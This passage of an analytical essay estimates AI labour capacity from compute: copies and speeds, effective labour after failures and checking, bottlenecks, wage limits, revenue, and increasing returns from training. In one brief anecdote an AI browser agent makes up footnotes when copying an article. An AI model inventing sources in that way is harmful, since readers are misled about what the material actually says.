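A cluster large enough to run Amodei's "millions" of copies is quite possible. If a developer increases model size and data equally, the number of copies its training cluster can run grows with the square root of training compute. The cluster for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the largest known one, would then run 2 million copies at 35 tokens a second each, as long as their contexts are short.

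His speeds are harder to add to that. Ten to a hundred times the speed of human thought is about 84 to 840 tokens a second. Even if total output stayed the same, the cluster could run only 840,000 copies at the lower speed or 84,000 at the higher. In practice the total would fall, because chips generate text less efficiently in the small batches that high speeds require. A developer can trade copies for speed, but multiplying the largest number of copies by the highest speed counts the same chips twice.

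The size of the training cluster is also a poor guide to how many chips a company could use. The example model's cluster is less than 1 percent of the 480,000 H100-equivalents on which OpenAI ran its models in autumn 2025. With that much computing power, the example model could process about 50 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 6 million to 210 million workers, depending on which of the two token methods one uses. A company whose model could do people's jobs would also have the money to rent more chips, though competitors or a government might already have claimed them.

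However, the first model to match people at their jobs may need far more tokens per task than GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks. If it has to think 100 times as long, as in Ord's example, the training cluster would do the work of 830 to 28,000 people instead of 83,000 to 2.8 million.

### The estimates compared

The results below are in different units because some analysts count running copies and others count the people whose work those copies could do. The last row is the example worked out above.

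| Date | Source | Chips counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | Copies at 10 words a second | 300,000 copies |
| 2024 | Amodei | A training cluster of about 2027 | Copies of the model | "Millions", at 10–100 times human speed |
| 2025 | AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's compute, late 2027 | Copies and thinking speed | About 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
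| October 2025 | Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips | Brain compute | About 100,000 workers |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips | Speed of thought | About 80 million workers |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips | Tokens per task | 2.4–24 million workers |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips | Both token methods combined | 7 million workers (400,000 to about 300 million) |
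| March 2026 | 01.me | The world's chips | Digital employees × speed at code and documents | 6.8 million digital employees, equal to 68–680 million people |
| October 2026 | Li and Bye | All chips shipped 2025–2027, leading models | Working hours | 33–171 million agents, equal to about 140–700 million full-time jobs |
| October 2026 | Li and Bye | The same chips, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Working hours | 1.9 billion agents, equal to 8 billion full-time jobs |
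| – | Example model | A cluster that trained it in 90 days | Both token methods | 83,000 to 2.8 million workers |

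## From worker-equivalents to economic output

The AI chips shipped through 2027 could run enough agents to work more hours than the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The agents wouldn't necessarily produce as much as those workers. They fail at some of the tasks they attempt and can't attempt others, and people have to check their work. Even good work adds little to economic output if a later step delays the finished product, or if nobody wants to pay for more of it.

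### Effective labour

A simple formula turns a number of agents into effective labour, which is AI work in human terms:

effective labour = copies × speed × hours × success rate × share of tasks covered

Speed is how much an agent gets through in an hour compared with a person, and hours is the agent's working week divided by a person's 40 hours. Counts of agents often use only copies and hours. On that basis, 24 million agents that never stop are equal to about 100 million full-time employees. The table adjusts that figure one factor at a time, with values chosen for illustration:

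| Factor | Headline assumption | Adjusted assumption | Workers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and hours | 24 million agents, 168 hours a week | – | 100 million |
| Speed | Same as a person | 70% of a person's | 70 million |
| Hours with work to do | 168 a week | 100 a week | 42 million |
| Success rate | 100% | 60% | 25 million |
| Tasks covered | All | 40% | 10 million |

None of these changes is extreme, but together they cut the workforce to a tenth. Agents could also be faster than people. If they worked ten times as fast instead of 30 percent slower, the workforce would be 143 million, which is more than the headline figure.

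The factors also depend on each other. If a company gives agents only the easier half of the tasks they can attempt, their success rate might rise from 60 to 90 percent. Coverage would fall from 40 to 20 percent, so effective labour would drop by a quarter, but the company would have far fewer mistakes to find and fix.

Coverage is the hardest factor to estimate. An agent that can do 40 percent of one person's job can use its remaining time to do the same 40 percent of somebody else's. But people still have to do the other 60 percent of both jobs, and neither job is finished until they do. Multiplying by coverage is a rough way to account for this.

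Tests reveal little about coverage because they favour tasks that software can mark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work tasks, while AI's effect on the economy was still muted. The author then tried using AI for three tasks from their own job at Epoch AI. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that the author would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article into a newsletter site but made up the footnotes. One person ran this trial in February 2026, spending less than an hour on each task, and newer models may do better.

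### Reliability and the cost of checking

METR's time horizons show how a model's reliability falls as tasks get longer. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50 percent horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80 percent horizon, the length it completes four times in five, is much shorter.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of ten hours and an 80 percent horizon of two. If its odds of success fall by the same proportion each time the task doubles in length, its success rates are:

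| Time a person needs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

A programmer with a good set of tests can hand this model a ten-hour task and lose little if it fails. For work that has to be right 99 times in 100, the same model is good for about three minutes at a time. (That figure extrapolates a long way from the two horizons, so it is only a rough guide.)

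METR's measurements can no longer show precisely how long a task the strongest models can complete. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model in that range might complete a week's work half the time, or it might manage only a couple of days' work at that success rate.

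Epoch AI cites a finding that agents' horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work done by looking at a screen and clicking. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes. These horizons also double about twice a year, so this work would lag behind programming by roughly three years.

Each failure also takes up people's time. Suppose a person needs a fifth as long to check a task as to do it, and redoes by hand whatever the agent got wrong. The person's time per finished task, as a share of doing it alone, is then 0.2 plus the failure rate:

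| Agent's success rate | Person's time per task | Tasks finished per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 times as many |
| 80% | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 25% | 4 times |
| 100% | 20% | 5 times |

As long as someone still checks everything, even a perfect agent makes this person only five times as productive. An agent with a success rate below 20 percent takes more time than it saves.

Mistakes that the person misses can be worse than those they catch. An agent might succeed 80 percent of the time, with the person missing a quarter of its failures. If each missed failure later takes five times as long to repair as doing the task by hand, the person's time per task rises from 40 to 60 percent of what it would be without the agent. Output per person then drops from 2.5 to 1.7 times what it would be without the agent.

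In the earlier example, agents attempt 17 million workers' worth of tasks to complete 10 million workers' worth. Checking all the attempted work at this rate would occupy 3.4 million people, so the net gain is under 7 million workers.

### Bottlenecks

Economists often describe how two kinds of work combine with a *constant-elasticity* production function:

Yʳ = w × Aʳ + (1 − w) × Hʳ

Y is output, A is the amount of work done on tasks AI can do, H is the amount done on tasks only people can do, and w is the weight of the AI tasks. Y, A and H all start at 1. The exponent r equals (s − 1)/s, where s is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. The two kinds of work are substitutes when s is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, like drafting contracts and having a lawyer approve them. When s is close to zero, output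 is limited by whichever kind of work is scarcer.

If the two kinds of tasks have equal weight and people's work stays the same, output changes as follows:

| AI work grows by | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.26 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Without limit | 1.26 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

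A hundred times as much AI work therefore raises output thirtyfold if people's tasks are easy to replace, but by only a quarter if they are very hard to replace. With complements, r is negative, so as A grows, Aʳ shrinks towards zero and output comes to depend only on H.

But a company or an economy doesn't have to leave its people where they were. If AI takes over half of the tasks, the people who did them can move to the other half and double the work done there. AI can also learn more of the tasks. The next table shows the most that output could grow with unlimited AI work, if people did everything at the start and w is the share of their time that AI takes over:

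| Share AI takes over | s = 0.25, people stay in their tasks | s = 0.25, people move | s = 0.5, people stay in their tasks | s = 0.5, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 8.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 460 | 100 | 10,000 |

Output depends heavily on moving workers to the tasks AI can't do, and on the final increases in coverage, the share of tasks it can do. The table is generous because it assumes that a displaced copywriter can do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it. Even so, a limit that looks severe today could loosen within a few years if coverage keeps widening. People mostly disagree about how quickly that will happen. The Epoch AI article predicts that bottlenecks will keep moving for longer than people think. For example, if Claude learned to prepare good questions for a podcast, the hard part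 would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) attempts to model the whole process. It links models of how compute improves AI, which work AI can automate, and how the economy grows when investment responds to what AI earns. Extra output can therefore pay for more compute, which lets AI automate more work and raises output again. Adjustment costs slow this loop because data centres and factories take time to build.

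GATE lets users try different assumptions, but its results are only as good as those assumptions. It has more than forty parameters, and Epoch AI itself says some optional additions make the simulation especially unstable. A more basic objection is that scarce materials, space and energy could hold back growth even after AI has learned every task, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion*, a reply to another growth model. They also want models to explain where the compute comes from, which GATE does at least partly by making investment respond to the economy.

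### What happened to software output

Programming should show whether these limits matter yet, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

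Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase was a general trend. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, the ratio fell to 1.46, which they take as their main estimate. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The team thinks those methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

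Splitting the same work into smaller pull requests doesn't explain the whole increase in their number, because their median size also rose, from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The number of pull requests rose by 12 percent in repositories from before 2022, which could be chance, and by 44 percent in later ones.

Review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. The company had reorganised its work to get past the limit, as the optimists would predict, and the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. That is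 reassuring about sudden failures, but the reversal rate is a poor measure of slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

Token use and output were only loosely connected at the company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. At about $19 per pull request, the tool was still cheap compared with an engineer's salary. But estimating the company's extra output from its token use would have overstated it by more than a factor of ten.

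A pull request is also some way from a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to trace the effect of AI through each stage of production. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The multiples below are for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. (A commit is one saved set of changes.)

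| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent rise in commits therefore led to a 30 percent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues find that the pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. With that value and the rounded figures in the table, the production function above implies that if nothing changed in the later stages, an unlimited number of pull requests would raise releases by only about 34 percent, slightly more than the 30 percent already seen.

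That condition probably won't hold for long. The calculation assumes human effort at each stage stays fixed, but real teams can move people from writing code to planning and testing, and newer agents may take on those stages too. The GitHub data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

Demirer's team then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, but in either case demand limited the value of the extra code.

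### How the cost of compute could limit wages

When an AI system can do a task as well as a person, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than the system costs. The most the task can pay is then

wage limit = compute needed for the task × price of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. It assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. It divides work into *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't. AI eventually takes on all of the bottleneck work, though people may still do some too. Some supplementary work stays with people because their wages are lower than the cost of the compute needed to automate it.

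Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim that most human work isn't important enough to automate, but Restrepo only raises that as a possibility for much of today's work. His condition also depends on price, so a valuable task can stay with people if enough of them will do it for less than the compute would cost.

Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output depends on the sum of available compute and human work, with each person's work counted as a certain amount of extra compute. A human-equivalent AI worker is then worth exactly as much as a person doing the same automated task, and output grows in step with compute. Wages settle at the value of the compute each person's work saves. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before such AI existed, but they stop rising with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

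Today's economy is probably far from that point. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about 2 × 10²² operations a second. Eight billion human brains would do 400 times as many, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the lowest figure Restrepo uses. The gap is smaller for tasks that current models do with little compute, but those models can't do the rest at all.

Failures and checking also raise the limit on wages. GPT-5 could attempt a one-hour software task for $1 to $10. If an attempt costs $5, works half the time and needs 12 minutes of checking by someone paid $60 an hour, each finished task costs ($5 + $12) / 0.5 = $34. Free tokens would lower that only to $24. A higher success rate or quicker checking would push wages down more than cheaper compute would.

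Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change during the transition to full automation. Early automation raises wages in their model because the economy becomes more productive while people's remaining tasks stay valuable. Later automation lowers wages, and they collapse as AI approaches full coverage of tasks, which takes 20 years in the baseline scenario and 5 in the aggressive one. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the effect on wages as a race between automation and the build-up of capital that makes people's remaining tasks more productive. If automation is too fast, wages can fall even if AI never covers every task. Compute may earn very high returns for a while, then become an ordinary kind of capital once there is enough of it.

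Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers will be better off, partly because wages have historically fallen when automation took over a job's most expert tasks. They also expect a slow transition, arguing that AI still costs orders of magnitude more than a person for many tasks. They cite a study of computer vision in which hiring people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

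Prices have since fallen much faster than that in some areas. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*, from September 2026, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has dropped by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. But a factory that wants a camera to spot faulty parts also has to collect its own data and adapt its production line, and those costs don't automatically fall when token prices do.

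### The revenue test

Buyers' spending gives a separate check on how much work agents will do. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute shipped through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye's range is equivalent to $26,000 to $53,000 a year per knowledge worker in the United States, although customers elsewhere would pay part of it.

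The comparison implies that companies are building for faster growth than they have had so far, which was already faster than any company their size had managed before. If demand doesn't keep up, prices have to fall or chips will stand idle. How much revenue survives depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. The table treats the trend as what buyers would spend at current prices and lets prices fall until customers use all the capacity:

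| If prices halve, buyers use | Prices fall to | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as much | 4–15% of today's | $0.2–0.4 trillion |
| Twice as much | 19–38% | $1 trillion |
| Four times as much | 43–62% | $1.6–2.3 trillion |

Revenue does not reach $2.6 trillion in any of these cases. However, the starting point may be too low, because the trend comes from years when prices were falling, so buyers might want more than $1 trillion of AI work at constant prices. The assumption of current prices also may not hold, since at a decline of 47 percent a quarter, the price of a fixed level of ability drops by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 in four to eight months. If prices fall because newer models need fewer chips, each chip can serve more agents and may earn as much as before. If they fall because sellers are competing for too few customers, each chip will earn less.

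There are signs of strong demand. Agents' token use on the routing service OpenRouter rose 14-fold between February and August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, while people's own use rose 2.8-fold. Agents' use grew faster than the 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity that Li estimated, but cached text explains nearly all of the difference between agents and people, and the data come from a single platform. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed American adults, published in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

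A glut would be good for customers, who could afford to have agents attempt a task several times or check each other's work. That would raise success rates and might replace some of the human checking that keeps AI work expensive. Cheap agents would also cap wages at a lower level wherever they can do the whole task. AI companies and their investors would bear the losses, since the companies would still have long contracts to pay for.

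## Why more compute can raise output more than proportionally

A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of its model and get twice as much work done. It can also train its next model with twice as much compute, and that model will need less compute for each task. If the company does both, its output more than doubles. Epoch AI traces this effect to the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI. The exchange rate c determines its size.

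### Output from training and running compute

Write f(T, I) for the output a company gets from T units of training compute and I units of running compute. The output could be lines of code of a certain quality, or research on better chips. Epoch AI makes two assumptions:

- With the same model, twice as much running compute gives twice as much output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) depends only on training.
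- One OOM of training compute can replace c OOMs of running compute, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ) for any x.

Setting x equal to T turns the second equation into f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). By the first assumption, the right-hand side is g(1) × I × Tᶜ, and g(1) is just a constant. Output is therefore proportional to

I × Tᶜ

If a company doubles both I and T, its output rises by a factor of 2 × 2ᶜ, or 2¹⁺ᶜ. The table covers most of the values of c that researchers have measured, plus zero, the value at which further training no longer improves the model.

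| Exchange rate, c | Output with twice the compute | Output with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.16 | 4.5 times | 145 times |
| 1.5 | 5.7 times | 316 times |

A company that divides its compute badly gets less output than it could, but these multiples still apply if it keeps the same split as it grows. The formula measures the amount of work, not its value. Epoch AI leaves out prices, although a large increase in AI work would probably lower them.

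Human workers don't offer the same advantage, because each person needs a separate education. A country that doubles both its workforce and the schooling each worker gets has to pay for four times as much schooling. With only twice the budget, it can double the number of workers but can't give each one more schooling, so output doubles. An AI company needs only twice the compute to run twice as many copies of a model with twice the training.

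Human economies can get increasing returns from research because everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. Doubling the population can double the work done with today's technology, and it also doubles the number of researchers improving that technology. Likewise, everyone can use a model once somebody has trained it. Epoch AI argues that AI benefits from innovation, as people do, and also from being copied.

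### How far the trade-off has to hold

Training and running compute can substitute for each other over only a few orders of magnitude, but a growing company doesn't have to make extreme trades between them. The trade-off needs to hold only for ratios of training to running compute (T/I) between two fixed limits.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a company that starts with 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same for running. If c is 1, the company can quadruple its output while the ratio stays between ½ and 2:

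| Step | Training (10²⁶ FLOP) | Running (10²⁶ FLOP) | T/I | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run twice as many copies | 1 | 2 | ½ | 2 |
| Exchange running for training | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Run twice as many copies again | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The company can then repeat these steps from the last row. For other limits, k₁ and k₂, each round multiplies both kinds of compute by h = (k₂/k₁)^(1/(1+c)) and output by h¹⁺ᶜ. Epoch AI's article gives the exponent in h as 1 + c, which would push the ratio outside the limits. Correcting the exponent fixes the proof and doesn't change the conclusion.

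The trade-off can't hold at ever larger scales, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation. Epoch AI points out that nothing could produce an original token with less than about 1 FLOP, yet endless increasing returns would eventually push the FLOP per token below that. This particular limit is remote. The example model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so at c = 1 it would need 200 billion times its original training compute to reach 1 FLOP.

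Long before then, extra training will probably stop helping with many tasks. If a model already translates routine letters without mistakes, a larger training run can do little except perhaps reduce the compute it needs per letter. Once training no longer does that either, output grows only in proportion to running compute. If c stays at 1 for another thousandfold increase in both kinds of compute and training then stops helping, output can grow a millionfold during that increase, but the next doubling of compute only doubles it. Easy tasks should reach this point sooner than hard ones, so a company's overall returns would probably decline gradually.

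### An economy in which chips make chips

Increasing returns have a much larger effect if the output is more chips. Epoch AI describes a toy economy in which AI systems can manufacture chips and use everything they produce to expand the stock. Let K be the number of chips. Half of them train models and half run them, c is 1, and both K and T start at 1. The equations are

dK/dt = (K/2) × T

dT/dt = K/2

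The first gives the rate at which running models produce new chips. The second adds each moment's training compute to a running total, T. Dividing the first by the second gives dK/dT = T, so K is T²/2 plus a constant. Because both start at 1, the constant is ½:

K = (T² + 1)/2

Putting this into the second equation gives dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, and the solution is T = tan((t + π)/4). The tangent becomes infinite when the angle reaches π/2, which happens at t = π. The number of chips becomes infinite at the same moment. (The unit of time is arbitrary. It is set so that the stock initially grows at a rate of 50 percent per unit.)

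| Chips | Time | Time taken by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 2.64 | 0.21 |
| Infinite | 3.14 | – |

Unlike in ordinary exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same time, each doubling here is faster than the last because the economy has more chips and each chip runs a better model. Epoch AI explains this informally by saying that T doubles whenever K does, which would double the growth rate when c is 1. In the actual solution, the growth rate rises more slowly because T is a running total and lags behind K, so a doubling of K eventually raises T and the growth rate by a factor of only about 1.4. Growth still accelerates for any c above zero.

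Of the assumptions that lead to infinitely many chips, which no real economy can produce, the lack of depreciation matters least. If chips wear out at 25 percent per unit of time, their number still becomes infinite, but at t = 3.66 instead of 3.14. Depreciation prevents this only at rates above about 120 percent, because the chips then run out before training has improved the models enough.

A bigger limit is that making chips also takes factories, energy and materials. Suppose these stay fixed and doubling the amount of AI work multiplies chip production by 2ᵃ, with a below 1. Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies production by 2 raised to the power a(1 + c). Growth accelerates only if a(1 + c) is above 1, so if c is 1, a has to be above ½. If c is 1 and a is 0.4, doubling the compute multiplies chip production by only 1.74, and growth gradually slows down. The true value of a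 for chip making is unknown but may well be low. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 the physical side of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital side.

A limit to the trade-off also keeps the stock of chips from becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose training stops helping once T reaches 10, at t = 2.74. The stock then grows exponentially, and at t = π it is about 370 times its starting size. That is still very fast, and the economy could double the growth rate by moving the training chips to running models.

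Today's AI industry is far from resembling this economy, because AI systems don't build chip factories and companies have to buy chips with money from customers and investors. The growth figures don't show the predicted acceleration either. According to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's figure for the year to mid-2026 was 2.6-fold.

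### Yearly growth in AI labour

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse essentially use the same production function, with c equal to about 1, to estimate how quickly the total amount of AI work is growing. They multiply the growth in compute for running models by the growth in *effective training compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra compute.

By one estimate, the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute for leading models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold, so effective training compute grew more than tenfold. The estimate assumes that this growth cuts the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability to about a tenth each year. The number of equally capable copies a company could run would then grow 2.5 × 10 = 25-fold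 a year.

More recent figures are similar, although the chip figure now depends on how one counts:

| Factor | Yearly growth, 2025 estimate | Yearly growth, 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold by arithmetic speed, 4.6-fold by capacity to run agents |
| Serving efficiency at fixed ability | About 10-fold | About 13-fold by price, which includes cheaper chips |
| Model quality, as effective training compute | 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold | 5 × 3 = 15-fold |

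The 2026 figure for training compute comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The figure of 15 assumes that algorithms are still improving threefold a year. Training runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips, partly because the leading companies have taken a larger share of that stock.

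Serving efficiency and model quality are mostly two ways of using the same improvement. A company that finds a better training method can offer the same ability from a smaller model, or more ability at the same running cost. Multiplying the two rows would count the method twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this by counting the whole gain as efficiency. They argue that companies would often do better to run fewer but smarter models, which would make the 25-fold figure an underestimate. Adding a threefold yearly gain from better prompting, tools and other improvements made after training would raise the figure to 75-fold, but they take the threefold figure from an informal estimate by Anthropic.

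The weakest step is probably the exchange rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that, under the Chinchilla rule, halving a model's running cost by reducing its parameters takes four times the effective training compute. That makes c about 0.5, so a tenfold gain in effective training compute would cut running costs only 3.2-fold, and AI labour would grow eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

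The paper compares the 25-fold figure for AI labour with the supply of human researchers, which grows by at most 4 percent a year. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the AI figure includes better methods and equipment, while the human figure leaves out the better tools people get each year. Even after a large correction for this, AI labour would still grow far faster.

Counting copies of a fixed model also leaves out the longer tasks that new models can do. Redwood Research finds that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months, even when it excludes runs that cost more than a set fraction of a human's wage. The result was similar for several cost limits. However, models may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so the observed costs may be lower than those of typical work.

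### The falling price of a given ability

Prices measure the improvement in efficiency more directly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the 13-fold yearly fall in prices since 2023 by finding the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The calculation includes the number of tokens each model uses, so a model with a low price per token doesn't count as cheap if it needs far more tokens.

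The speed at which prices fall varies a lot. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that prices fall faster for mathematics than for games, and much faster soon after a model first reaches a score than two years later. Gundlach and colleagues find slower declines overall. An earlier Epoch AI study, which compared prices per token, found a very wide range of speeds and warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

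| Measurement | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, average | 13-fold |
| Mathematics benchmarks | 16- to 19-fold |
| Game benchmarks | 7- to 10-fold |
| Five benchmarks, when a model first reaches a score | 75-fold |
| Five benchmarks, two years later | 4.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold |
| Earlier Epoch AI study, per token | 9- to 900-fold |

Single examples can give a misleading picture of how fast prices fall. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. That 725-fold fall works out to about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate.

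Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The report doesn't test this explanation, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware. If it is right, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profits, which make AI work cheaper to buy but don't reduce the number of chips it needs.

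The average also describes a buyer who constantly switches to the cheapest model, which Pplware notes real users don't do. Pplware adds that developers may train models specifically for the tests. The cost of a task completed by an agent, including failed attempts and human checking, has probably fallen more slowly than 13-fold a year.

If the longer history of computing is a guide, cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of the decline. Pplware reports that the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year between 1940 and 2001. *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that this series ends more than twenty years before the AI data begin, so it does not measure recent chips.

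### Counting each improvement once

Newer chips raise agent capacity and also lower prices. Multiplying Li's 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity by the 13-fold fall in prices, to get 60-fold annual growth in AI labour, would therefore count the chips' effect twice.

A better method is to multiply the growth in spending on compute by the fall in the price of a given ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys rises about 1.35-fold a year. If total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, spending on it grew about 2.6 / 1.35 = 1.9-fold. Each dollar also bought 13 times as much AI work, so total AI work grew about 25-fold.

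This matches the estimate from 2025, but the agreement may be partly luck. AI labour grew 10- to 19-fold based on Gundlach and colleagues' price declines, and about ninefold based on the slower decline for older abilities. If profit margins shrank, all of these figures would be lower. Recent growth was perhaps 8- to 25-fold a year for work that models can already do.

### Whether growth can outlast the chip build-out

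Capacity can't keep growing 3.3-fold a year for very long. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses. Five more years of 3.3-fold growth would multiply capacity by almost 400. Even if the energy needed for each operation halved every two years, the chips would then need about 690 gigawatts.

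The cost grows quickly too. Epoch AI found that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking made up 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold a year, keeping total computing power growing 3.3-fold a year requires 2.4 times as much investment each year. Investment would reach about 20 percent of today's GDP after three years, or after four if computing power grew at the more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. AI could ease this limit by making the economy larger, but it would have to do so very soon.

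These limits are a few years away. That fits Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic, in which Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before running into power and other limits. At fivefold a year, that would take a little under six years.

When the build-out slows, several sources of growth in AI labour slow together, because the same chips are used to run models, train them and carry out the experiments that lead to better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main projection assumes that algorithms improve about 5.4-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute, so progress in algorithms slows as well. The table compares that assumption with one in which algorithms keep improving threefold a year however fast training compute grows. In both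 cases, c is 1 and training and running compute grow at the same rate.

| Yearly growth in compute | Growth in AI labour if algorithms slow with compute | Growth in AI labour if algorithms keep improving threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 26-fold | 33-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 19-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |
| None | None | 3-fold |

Increasing returns also mean that slower growth in compute reduces the growth of AI labour more than proportionally. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and algorithmic progress slows too, AI labour grows threefold a year instead of 12-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's most cautious scenario, training runs stop growing, but algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the compute used to run AI doubles, so AI labour grows fivefold a year.

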